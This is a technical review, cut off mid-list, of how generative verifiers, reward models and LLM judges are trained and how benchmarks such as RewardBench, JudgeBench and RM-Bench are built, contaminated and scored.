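# Do trained generative verifiers generalise beyond their own outputs? Testing reward and judge models against larger general-purpose models

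## Generative verifiers, and what it means for one to generalise beyond its own outputs

A generative verifier is a language model that judges whether an answer is correct by writing text, usually a few lines of reasoning followed by a verdict. Developers use verifiers to pick the best of several answers from another model (the generator) and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Simple programs can check some answers, but they fail easily. V, Rathee and Anand (2025) point out in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* that a rule-based checker can miss that "2 hours" and "120 minutes" mean the same thing, and it is hard to write any rule for checking an essay.

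Papers on verifiers often claim that a small trained model matches or beats a much larger commercial one. For example, *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its 8-billion-parameter model surpasses leading proprietary judges. The claim rests on an average over two benchmarks (81.1 against 79.6), and both commercial models in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from mid-2024. On *RewardBench* (2024) alone, a public set of answer pairs with the better answer marked, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.1, slightly behind GPT-4o at 86.7 and ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 84.2. An earlier paper, *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025), reported a RewardBench score of 88.2 for a 7-billion-parameter judge, above the same GPT-4o score.

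Some of these judges learned from a narrow range of answers. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct partly on answers written by that model and its 32-billion-parameter version. Its RewardBench score rose from 79.1 to 86.0. Someone who wants to use such a judge on another model's answers, to questions outside its training data, needs to know what the judge got better at.

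### Reward models that output a number

A reward model is a model that scores an answer. In its classic form it is a language model whose text output has given way to a single number, and developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt in which someone has marked the better one. The formula that turns two scores into a prediction comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

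$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers, and $P(A \succ B)$ is the predicted probability that people prefer A. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted probability is about 0.82. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the answer people preferred, so the loss for this pair is 0.20 if they preferred A and 1.70 if they preferred B. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. A Bradley-Terry score therefore ranks answers to one prompt, but has no fixed threshold above which an answer is right.

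When answers are clearly right or wrong, developers often train the model without preference pairs, as a classifier that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. Researchers call this a discriminative verifier. Like the Bradley-Terry model, it does not generate text.

Generating text does not automatically make a judge more accurate. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) trained a Bradley-Terry model and generative models on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and compared them. The Bradley-Terry model and the better generative ones all scored around 73 to 74% on held-out data from the same source.

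### How a generative verifier arrives at a score

The present form of the method dates from *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, August 2024), which recast verification as ordinary text prediction. The prompt contains a problem, a candidate solution and an instruction to verify step by step. The model writes out a check, which is followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the model's next token is the verdict.

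A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so there is more to read off than a bare Yes or No. The score is the probability of "Yes":

$$r(x,y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v, I)$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ the solution, $v$ the written check and $I$ the closing question. Any single check may contain a slip. Zhang and colleagues therefore sample $K$ different checks and average the results:

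$$r_K(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i, I)$$

If four checks gave 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0, the solution would score 0.3. Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, although it is an average. They mostly use 32 samples.

In one of their examples, a man cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each before a 20% discount for taking both. The candidate solution treats $10 as the price of both services together, so it prices the bundle at $8. A discriminative verifier gives this solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier's written check corrects the starting price to $20, and its averaged score is 0.0015. The written checks sometimes contain errors themselves. In another example, the verifier correctly rejects a solution that divides minutes by hours, but it also marks a correct addition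 as wrong.

Training uses the same objective as any other fine-tuning on text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{verify}}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{correct}})$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the usual next-token loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the text it should produce. $D_{\text{verify}}$ contains problems and solutions with a model check and verdict. $D_{\text{correct}}$ contains correct solutions, so that the verifier keeps learning to solve problems. The loss on $D_{\text{correct}}$ is weighted by $\lambda$, which is 1/4 in the maths experiments.

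For the main experiment, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Zhang and colleagues kept at most 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions per problem. Gemini also wrote checks of these solutions, using a correct solution that the verifier would never see, and the team filtered the checks against an automatic answer checker. They then trained small open Gemma models on this data and tested them with Best-of-N, which samples N solutions, keeps the one the verifier scores highest, and counts how often it is right. With a 9-billion-parameter verifier, the share of test problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. The trained Gemma models were also better judges than Gemini 1.0 Pro when both used the same number of votes.

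The earliest work on generative verifiers already compared a small trained verifier with a more capable general model. But the test solutions came from Gemini 1.0 Pro, the same model that had written the training solutions.

Those models are long out of date, but the scoring rule is still in use. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) takes the difference between the Yes and No scores of a 32-billion-parameter generative reward model and maps it to a reward between 0 and 1. A model that writes out its judgement can also reach its token limit before giving a verdict, a failure that a model outputting only a number does not have. For the judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a limit of 4,096 tokens cut accuracy on the benchmark JudgeBench from 88.3 to 83.7 because some outputs never reached the verdict.

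### Judging one answer or two

"Judge" is a broader term for any language model, prompted or trained, that rates answers or picks the better one, whether for correctness, helpfulness or style. A general-purpose model needs only a prompt to act as a judge.

Zhang and colleagues' verifier is pointwise: it scores each solution alone. A pairwise judge sees two answers side by side. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, describe it as a mapping

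$$(Q, R_1, R_2) \longrightarrow (C, \hat{V})$$

from a question and two responses to an optional written explanation $C$ and a verdict $\hat{V}$ on which response is better. A judge restricted to those two verdicts has to name a winner even when both answers are wrong. Most generative reward models are pairwise all the same, as *CE-RM* (2026) notes, and this affects how developers test them. They usually have the judge label pairs of answers and train another model on the labels, whereas a pointwise score can serve directly as the reward in reinforcement learning.

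### Three ways to train a judge

All the usual recipes start from comparisons whose right verdict the developers already know.

In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, a teacher model writes judgments, developers discard those with the wrong verdict, and the judge learns to reproduce the rest token by token. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of biomedical judges, trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, this way on about 48,000 teacher judgments.

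Preference optimisation also uses the bad judgments, which seems to help. Its common form, direct preference optimisation, raises the probability of a good judgment relative to a bad one on the same comparison. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) found that a judge trained on such contrasts was more accurate than one trained on good judgments alone, on every dataset tested. The difference was larger in *Generative Reward Models*, where Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.4% on UltraFeedback after imitation, no better than the 67.75% it scored when prompted to reason, and 73.9% after preference optimisation.

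Reinforcement learning does not need text written by a teacher. The judge writes several judgments of the same pair, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the known label and 0 if it does not. The popular algorithm GRPO weights each judgment by how its reward compares with the others in its group. If two of eight judgments are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right judgment gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right, the pair provides no training signal, which is why Chen and colleagues kept only comparisons that their judge got right between two and six times out of eight.

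*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this the dominant method and objects that every token gets the same credit, including the tokens where the judge chooses its criteria. A judgment that favours the longer answer still earns the full reward if it happens to be right. Chen and colleagues try to fix this by multiplying the reward for the verdict by a second score, which measures how well the differences named in the judgment match reference evidence. Sun and colleagues have the judge solve the problem first, then give half the reward for the solution and half for the verdict.

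### Two meanings of "own outputs"

A verifier's "own outputs" can mean answers generated with the verifier's own weights. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a coding agent that compares pairs of attempts from its own training run. Every ten steps, the researchers checked 200 of its comparisons against those of another model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement mostly stayed between 0.6 and 0.7 macro F1 (where 1 is perfect) but fell somewhat at later checkpoints. Because the judge and the answers change together during training, a change in either could have caused the drop. Errors by Kimi could also have contributed, since its judgments are not ground truth.

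"Own outputs" can also mean answers from the model that supplied the training data, even if the verifier was built from a different model. In Zhang and colleagues' maths experiments, Gemma verifiers judged Gemini's solutions, so no model was tested on its own answers. In their word-sorting task, Gemma 2B wrote the answers and was also the starting point for the verifier, so the two meanings coincide.

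*Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) shows why it helps to keep them apart. It trained the same model, Llama 3 70B, on different sets of answers and judgments. When Llama supplied the judgments, training on Llama's answers gave 81.4 on RewardBench and training on answers from Mixtral, another open model, gave 80.0. The small advantage of self-written answers comes entirely from the safety category (85.0 against 72.8). Mixtral's answers gave higher scores in the other three categories, and the best judge overall, at 83.9, was trained on Mixtral's judgments of Mixtral's answers.

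In the remaining pages "own outputs" carries a note of which meaning applies.

### What can change between training and test

Singh and colleagues treat a judge's input as a draw from two distributions, one of questions and one of responses, and vary them separately. In practice more than two things can shift:

| What changes | Example | What a clean test holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Training on Gemini's answers, testing on Llama's | Questions, and roughly how often the generator is right |
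| Generator strength | An older model gives way to one that solves twice as many problems | Questions |
| Questions | New problems from the same collection | Generator |
| Domain | From school maths to law or programming | Generator and answer format |
| Answer format | From a single number to a matrix, or to a log of an agent's actions | Domain |
| Judging prompt | From pairwise to pointwise, or a different wording | The answers themselves |

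Success on one row is weak evidence of success on the next because a verifier can reach a correct verdict in different ways. It can work out the answer itself and compare, which should carry over to a new generator but fails when the questions become too hard. It can also learn the mistakes that one generator tends to make, which would help with new questions to that generator but perhaps not with another generator. Or it can rely on length and formatting, which works only as long as they happen to correlate with the right label.

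Experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest that how well a model judges answers depends largely, but not entirely, on how well it can solve the problems itself. Models that solved more problems also judged better, and all the models tested reached about 95% accuracy when the prompt included the true answer. Without it, they misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems they could solve.

Zhang and colleagues' transfer results belong in the rows for questions. Verifiers trained only on grade-school problems raised accuracy from 28% to 44.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 47.6% to 56.1% on college mathematics. The college result shows transfer to harder questions, but Gemini 1.0 Pro still wrote the solutions. Much of the gain had little to do with generated text, since a discriminative verifier with the same training reached 53.0% on the college problems.

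Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on weaker models' answers to olympiad-style maths problems all did worse on stronger models' answers. In the other direction, judges trained on stronger models' answers did about as well on weaker models' answers as judges trained on those. On new questions, imitation mostly produced the smallest losses, but no training recipe stood out when the generator became stronger. A developer therefore could not have used performance on new questions to choose a recipe for next year's generator.

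Tests that change only the generator, while keeping its strength roughly equal, are harder to find. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) comes close, though its verifiers are programs rather than language models. It built them from GPT-4.1's outputs, and they often worked on other models' outputs, with gains of up to 54.4 F1 points. Some transferred only weakly, and a few made results slightly worse.

Answer format can reverse the usual ranking of trained and untrained judges. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tested verifiers that compare an answer with a reference, on questions whose answers are mathematical objects. The trained verifiers were correct less than 90% of the time, mainly because they rejected correct answers. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model not trained as a verifier, reached 92.26%.

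The judging prompt can affect a judge's score, though it is easy to overlook as a detail of the set-up. In *Generative Reward Models*, the untrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.60% on RewardBench when it output its choice directly, and 75.18% when the prompt asked for reasoning and the researchers pooled several samples. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 50.86 on JudgeBench with a plain prompt and 56.57 with a more elaborate one. How much of the answer the prompt includes also matters. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), models that judged their own answers did better in maths and coding when they saw the full reasoning, but much worse in instruction following. Sun and colleagues ran each rival judge with the prompt from its own paper where they could find one, which is fair to the rivals but doesn't show how they would do with other prompts.

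A verifier can still perform well when several things change at once. *OSReward* (2026) reports on a 9-billion-parameter judge of computer-use agents, programs that operate a screen on a user's behalf. The judge beat every general-purpose open model in the comparison, including one about 44 times its size, on three independently built benchmarks whose tasks and agent runs were not in its training data. It mainly transferred its skill at catching failed runs. However, all three benchmarks cover only computer use, so the result doesn't show whether the judge would generalise to maths or essays.

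## Choosing a benchmark: how RewardBench-style tests are built and contaminated

Papers on verifiers mostly report scores on a few public benchmarks. To interpret these scores, a reader needs to know where the questions came from, which models wrote the answers and who decided which answers were right. It also matters whether the same model wrote both the right and wrong answers to a question. If a strong model wrote the right answers and a weak one wrote the wrong ones, a judge can score well just by recognising the stronger model's prose.

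### RewardBench

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a benchmark assembled largely from existing datasets. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and people verified which was which. A judge gets a point whenever it prefers the better answer, so guessing gives 50%.

The pairs vary a lot in what they require of a judge. In 100 of the 358 Chat pairs, the better answer comes from GPT-4 Turbo and the worse one from Alpaca 7B, a small early chat model. In most of the 456 Chat Hard pairs, which are adversarial, the worse answer reads well but responds to a slightly different request. The 740 Safety pairs test whether a judge prefers a refusal when the request is dangerous and a real answer when the request is harmless but contains alarming words.

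Nearly half of the benchmark, 1,431 pairs, falls under Reasoning. Of these, 984 contrast a correct program with a buggy one, and the two often differ by only one or two tokens. The other 447 contrast a human-written solution to a maths problem with a wrong solution from a model. A judge could get all 447 right by telling human writing from machine writing, without checking the maths. The maths pairs also don't test whether a judge accepts a correct model-written solution, which any verifier has to do in practice.

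RewardBench's overall score has been calculated in more than one way. Lambert and colleagues averaged five sections, giving half weight to the fifth, which contains about 17,200 pairs from older preference datasets. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) averaged only the other four. The reward model ArmoRM scored 89.0 by the first method and 90.8 by the second.

### Why a good RewardBench score does not show transfer to other generators

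The judge that Sun and colleagues trained partly on Qwen models' answers improved on RewardBench. Other models and people wrote RewardBench's answers, but the questions and domains also differed from those in training, so the improvement doesn't by itself show that the judge's skill carried over to new generators. The judge may have become better at solving problems, or at comparing two answers in the benchmark's format, and either would raise the score regardless of who wrote the answers.

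A fall in accuracy is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a verifier correctly judges 90% of its training generator's answers to new questions but scores 80% on RewardBench. The ten-point drop could come from unfamiliar generators, harder questions, or safety prompts that its training never covered. Easy pairs, such as GPT-4 Turbo against Alpaca, could also hide a real loss. Reasoning is only one of four sections, so three quarters of the usual average comes from skills that the developer of a maths verifier may not claim it has.

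Testers can't use RewardBench's published pairs to vary only the model that wrote the answers, because hardly any question comes with comparable right and wrong answers from several models.

### RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, replaced most of the recycled material. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots. The team also checked the prompts for overlap with twenty widely used benchmarks. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. The labels come from different sources in different domains:

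| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer wrong | How the team decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | A false claim, often deep in the text | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It breaks a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program tested the rule, and people checked each item |
| Math | 183 | A wrong result | A majority vote among model answers, then a manual check of each item |
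| Safety | 450 | It complies where it should refuse | GPT-4o applied rubrics, then people checked each item |
| Focus | 495 | It answers a slightly different question | The method of producing the answers fixes the label |
| Ties | 102 | It is not among the many valid answers | Manual check |

In one Math item, a triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°, and a wrong answer is that it is obtuse because 80° is more than 90°.

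Ties covers questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Reward models are scored on whether every valid answer scores above every invalid one, and on whether the gap between valid and invalid answers is larger than the spread among the valid ones. A reward model that gives red 3.0, green 2.6 and brown 1.0 meets both criteria. If it gives red 9.0 instead, the valid answers still rank first, but the gap between red and green (6.4) is much larger than the gap between green and brown (1.6). Reinforcement learning with such a reward model would mainly teach the policy to say "red".

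People wrote some of the answers, and twenty models wrote the rest. Malik and colleagues wanted a wide pool of models because they had found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model. But the pool differs by domain. Five strong models wrote the instruction-following answers, while twelve models, some of them tiny, wrote the safety answers. A judge's higher score in one domain may therefore reflect which models wrote the answers as well as the subject. The newest models in the pool date from late 2024, so the benchmark is also weak evidence of how a judge would handle answers from 2026 models.

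The domains differ in how well they control for which model wrote each answer within an item. In the instruction-following domain, one model wrote all four answers, because otherwise a judge might have to weigh a good answer that broke the rule against a poor one that followed it. This control is harder in the safety domain. Most recent models refuse when they should, so the team had to get many of the wrong answers from weaker models or by jailbreaking. A judge that recognised those models' style would have an advantage in identifying the wrong answers.

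More than half of the factuality items use wrong answers from models instructed to make subtle mistakes. Reward models caught these mistakes more easily than those models make without being told to. A verifier in use will mostly face the second kind, so its score on this domain may somewhat overstate how well it catches them.

### JudgeBench, and one answer's way through it

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) takes both answers in each pair from the same model, so a judge can't use authorship as a clue. The researchers had GPT-4o answer each question several times, then paired one of its correct answers with one of its incorrect answers. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question reliably will also have trouble telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. The pairs use questions from existing tests with known solutions: 154 from MMLU-Pro (college-level exam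 questions), 98 on reasoning and 56 on maths from LiveBench, and 42 from LiveCodeBench (programming contest problems).

One ten-option MMLU-Pro question is about which muscle works hardest when the lower jaw moves to the right. GPT-4o correctly concluded that it was the left lateral pterygoid, option I. The prompt also told it to repeat its chosen letter five times so that a program could find the answer, but GPT-4o wrote "IIIIi", with a lower-case letter at the end. The program found no valid answer and marked the response wrong. In a second check, GPT-4o mini compared the response with the official solution and marked it right.

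Tan and colleagues discarded every answer on which the two checks disagreed, including this one. If they had relied on the program alone, they could have paired this answer, as the "incorrect" one, with another that named the same muscle. A judge would then have had to penalise a typing slip to get the point. The two checks agreed on 97.7% of GPT-4o's roughly 7,000 answers to MMLU-Pro questions, which leaves about 160 disagreements, a large number compared with the benchmark's 350 pairs.

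The team started with 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, 100 for each of 14 disciplines. It dropped most of them because GPT-4o did not give both correct and incorrect answers. From the 347 that remained, the team drew 11 pairs per discipline at random. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, and in the finished benchmark correct and incorrect answers are almost equally long, at 562 and 561 tokens on average. A judge therefore gains nothing by favouring long answers or a particular model's style.

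This makes JudgeBench a good test of whether a judge can recognise a correct answer. It also tests how a verifier handles an unfamiliar generator if the verifier's training contained no GPT-4o answers, but it covers only that one generator, and the questions will usually be new to the verifier too.

The selection also puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage as a judge, because the pipeline keeps only questions that GPT-4o answers inconsistently. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this and built a second set from Claude's answers to measure the effect. A small verifier that beats GPT-4o on the main set does so on questions chosen for GPT-4o's weaknesses. Other general-purpose models don't have this handicap, so they make a fairer comparison.

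### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built a benchmark in two parts, one for human preference and one for correctness. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

The preference part consists of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. The votes came from 6,120 people, and the questions are in more than 121 languages. The votes were sampled so that each of the 20 models appeared about equally often. They are the right evidence of whether a judge agrees with ordinary users, but weak evidence about correctness, since people can prefer a well-written wrong answer.

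For the correctness part, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini answered questions from five public tests: MMLU-Pro, MATH, GPQA (science questions), MBPP Plus (programming) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check). Each model wrote 32 answers to every question it received, and each test's own checker marked them. The team discarded questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, and most of those where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of its answers were right. This left 2,555 sets of 32 answers, or 81,760 in all. For pairwise judges, the team drew five pairs from each set, each with one right and one wrong answer.

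Of the benchmarks here, this one comes closest to testing transfer between generators. A single model wrote all the answers in each set, so style reveals little about which answer is correct, and a tester can calculate a verifier's accuracy separately on each of the four models' answers. However, each model received its own random sample of up to 500 questions per test, and the filter then removed different questions for each. If a verifier did worse on GPT-4o mini's answers than on Llama's, part of the reason could be that GPT-4o mini's remaining questions were harder. A tester can reduce this problem by counting only the questions that remain for both models.

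### RM-Bench, and a newer test with identical answers

*RM-Bench* (2024) draws on the same pool of prompts as RewardBench and tests whether a judge can pick the right answer regardless of presentation. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes it as having about 1,330 prompts, each with three right and three wrong answers. Each set of three has one concise answer, one detailed answer in plain text and one detailed answer with formatting. Comparing every right answer with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The styles match in three of these ("normal"), the right answer has the more elaborate style in three ("easy"), and the wrong answer does in the other three ("hard").

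A judge that always chose the more elaborate answer would score 100% on the easy comparisons, where the better answer is also the more elaborate one, and 0% on the hard ones, where it is the plainer one. If it guessed whenever the styles matched, its overall accuracy would be 50%, the same as that of a judge that always guessed, so its bias would show only in the separate scores for the three kinds of comparison. Among nearly 40 reward models, even the best struggled to beat guessing on the hard comparisons. A verifier that had learned to rely on length and formatting would also do badly on them.

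Among these benchmarks, only Ties checks whether a judge favours one of several equally good answers. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) adds another such test to RewardBench 2. The judge receives a right answer and an exact copy of it, and any preference between them is an error. The experiment also included ordinary pairs in both orders, with 2,910 judgments in total on 485 RewardBench 2 prompts. The thresholds, set before judging began, were 5% for errors on identical pairs and 75% for agreement with the original labels. The one judge tested, a compressed version of the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, passed both. The test fills a gap in RewardBench 2 but reuses its prompts and answers, so it adds no answers from new generators.

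### Which claim needs which benchmark

| Claim about a verifier | Suitable benchmark | What the score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It recognises correct answers when style gives no clue | JudgeBench | Only GPT-4o wrote the answers, and GPT-4o is at a disadvantage as a judge |
| It works on answers from several models | Correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, with a score for each generator | The questions are public, and the sets differ somewhat between generators |
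| It agrees with what users prefer | Human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations | Whether the preferred answers are correct |
| Length and formatting do not mislead it | RM-Bench, with easy, normal and hard reported separately | Whether it copes with new questions |
| It handles new everyday questions in several domains | RewardBench 2, by domain | Whether questions or generators caused a loss |
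| It treats equally good answers alike | Ties, plus the test with identical answers | Ties has just 102 prompts |
| It beats a judge from a 2024 paper | RewardBench | Near-ceiling scores and overlap with training data |
| It works on one particular new model's answers | None of these: the tester has to collect answers from that model | Depends on the questions chosen |

A developer who claims only that a verifier beats older ones can still use RewardBench. The claim that most needs testing is that a verifier trained on one model's answers also works on other models' answers, and the second and last rows matter most for that claim.

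### The overlap in Skywork's training data

All of these tests assume that the judge wasn't trained on the test material. The best-documented exception is Skywork-Reward, a pair of reward models that output a number. Liu and colleagues trained them on about 80,000 preference pairs from public sources, and as of October 2024 the larger, 27-billion-parameter model led the RewardBench leaderboard. The RewardBench team then told Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 of their training prompts appeared to overlap with the benchmark.

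The overlapping prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset. Its makers gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, only the opening of a chat, with the user's message left blank, and the model generated a plausible question. The RewardBench team suspects that Llama had been trained on the benchmark's prompts and reproduced them, though Liu and colleagues say the root cause is unclear. Some of RewardBench's own prompts come from Alpaca, a popular training dataset, so they were already training data when the benchmark was built.

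The RewardBench team's script looks for runs of seven to thirteen consecutive words that a training prompt shares with a benchmark prompt. It also found overlap in other widely used data:

| Preference dataset | Training prompts that match RewardBench | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork, original | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork, cleaned | 445 | 460 |

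Liu and colleagues removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs and retrained both models on the remaining 77,000. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27-billion-parameter model's from 93.8 to 94.3, although one would expect both to fall. Retraining again without any matching prompts gave nearly the same results. They guess that the scores rose because many of the deleted pairs expressed preferences that differed from RewardBench's.

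That is plausible, because only the prompts overlapped. In Magpie Ultra, Llama generated the answers, and the preferred one was chosen using ArmoRM's scores. A model trained on this data was therefore exposed to some of RewardBench's prompts, but not to its answers or labels. Training on a prompt with a different pair of answers might help a little, but it would hurt if the label conflicted with the benchmark's.

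The result is reassuring about this particular overlap but not about contamination in general, since a dataset containing RewardBench's actual pairs could have a very different effect. The gains are also small, and Liu and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs. The changes were uneven too, with the larger model gaining 2.0 points in Reasoning and losing 1.5 in Chat Hard.

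### Fitting a benchmark without copying it

A benchmark can lose its value even if no test item ends up in the training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes three routes by which test information reaches a model. Training and test items can come from the same source. Test items can be near-duplicates of training items, which a search for identical text will miss. Developers can also run the same test repeatedly and keep the changes that raise the score.

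RewardBench's maths pairs could be contaminated by the first route, because they come from PRM800K, which many developers also use to train reward models. Tan and colleagues note that the best models score up to 97% on the maths and coding pairs, and they think contamination is the likely cause. The pairs may also be easy, since a judge can solve the maths ones by recognising human writing, as described above. Whatever the cause, scores this high leave little room to distinguish between good models.

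The third route is harder to avoid because developers normally work this way. Liu and colleagues compared eight loss functions by the RewardBench scores of the resulting models. After releasing Skywork-Reward, they filtered and extended the training data further and reached 96.8 with the larger model. They decided not to release the new models yet, partly because they couldn't tell whether the higher scores meant better rewards or overfitting.

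Malik and colleagues looked for signs of such fitting across many models. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. That drop alone is weak evidence of fitting, because choosing among four answers is harder than choosing between two. A judge that beats any single wrong answer 90% of the time would beat all three only 73% of the time, if its errors were independent.

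Malik and colleagues' more telling comparison is between reward models they trained themselves and models from other developers. For 17 of their own models, scores on the two versions of RewardBench had a correlation of 0.97. The scores agreed less closely for the outside models, which Malik and colleagues read as a possible sign that those models had been tuned to version 1. But they had deliberately trained some of their own models on reversed labels, and a few very bad models raise a correlation. The outside models also differ more in design and training data, which would weaken the correlation even without tuning. The comparison is a reason to suspect tuning, but it can't show how many points any particular model gained from it.

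### Leaks in the base models of 2026

Most trained verifiers start from an open base model, so cleaning the preference data removes only some of the contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four recent base models for memorised test items. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out another question from the same test, with its options or context and the official answer, none of which was in the prompt.

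Several of the 20 tests they used are sources for the judge benchmarks above:

| Test | Judge benchmark that uses it | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | RewardBench (code, through HumanEvalPack) | 96.3% | 73.8% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| GPQA | Preference Proxy Evaluations | 34.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MBPP+ | Preference Proxy Evaluations | 7.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
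| MMLU-Pro | JudgeBench, Preference Proxy Evaluations | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures are minimums, because a paraphrase or a different correct program doesn't count as a match. HumanEval+ is an extended version of HumanEval, yet only 6.1% of it counted as leaked in the ERNIE model, probably because the official solutions differ in wording.

A judge that has memorised the correct answers has a large advantage, much like the models that were given the true answer by Sun and colleagues. A verifier built on the ERNIE base model could have that advantage on some GPQA questions without having learned anything about checking answers. It would appear to transfer well to new generators, because the correct answer to a question is the same whichever model responds, but it would do worse on questions it hadn't memorised.

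Contamination can bias a comparison between a small verifier and a large general-purpose model in favour of either one. *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which even limited contamination inflated scores, more so for larger models. But overlap between the benchmark and preference data would help only the specialised verifier that trained on that data.

### Checks a tester can run

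The easiest check is to search for word sequences that appear in both the benchmark and any of the data used to train the verifier. The search should cover answers as well as prompts, since Skywork's case suggests that a shared prompt alone may have little effect. It can still miss a good deal because, as *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) explains, models may have seen paraphrases, or blog posts that work through a test problem in different words.

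For an open base model, the tester can add the continuation check from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. That study also recalculated each model's score with every leaked item marked wrong, which moved the ERNIE model from first to last among the four. This correction lowers a pairwise judge's score too much, because guessing would have got half of the leaked items right. Reporting accuracy separately on leaked and clean items is more informative. A judge that does much better on the leaked items may be relying on memory, although those items could also be easier.

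Testers can also check for contamination by making small changes to the test items, which works even for models available only through an interface. The same study tested two models on 89 programming tasks and on altered versions of them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%, though some of that drop could be because the altered tasks were harder. For a judge model, a tester could change the numbers in a maths problem and in both answers, then check by hand that the right answer is still right. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a transformed version of RewardBench can end up in training data like any other public test.

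New questions are safer still. JudgeBench's pipeline works on any dataset whose answers a program can check, so a tester can run it on questions published after the verifier's base model finished training and use a current generator to answer them. Frick and colleagues note that they can collect new votes from Chatbot Arena at any time. If new questions aren't available, testers can compare models with different training cut-off dates, as *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) does for a dataset that its makers kept offline until release. A jump in scores among models trained after the release would suggest a leak, unless those models are also better in general.

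It also helps to leave out models that trained on data similar to the test sets, as *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) did with reward models. A developer can apply the same rule to the rival models in a results table, or at least mark the ones it would exclude.

None of these checks can detect whether a developer picked the best of many versions by benchmark score. Developers can avoid this problem by choosing the final version on other data and running the benchmark once. The experiment with identical answers came close to this standard. It excluded the RewardBench 2 prompts used in earlier rounds, along with similar ones, and fixed its thresholds in advance. Even so, according to the paper, using separate prompts does not prove that the judge's training data was uncontaminated.

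## Scoring a verifier: answer order, chance levels and error bars

Tan and colleagues report that GPT-4o with a plain prompt scored 50.86% on JudgeBench, and they describe this as no better than guessing. Under their scoring rule, however, a judge that guessed would get about 25%. The score depends a good deal on how the tester turns written judgments into a number, so it helps to fix the procedure before running the benchmark:

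1. Show the judge each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders.
2. Extract the verdict from each written judgment.
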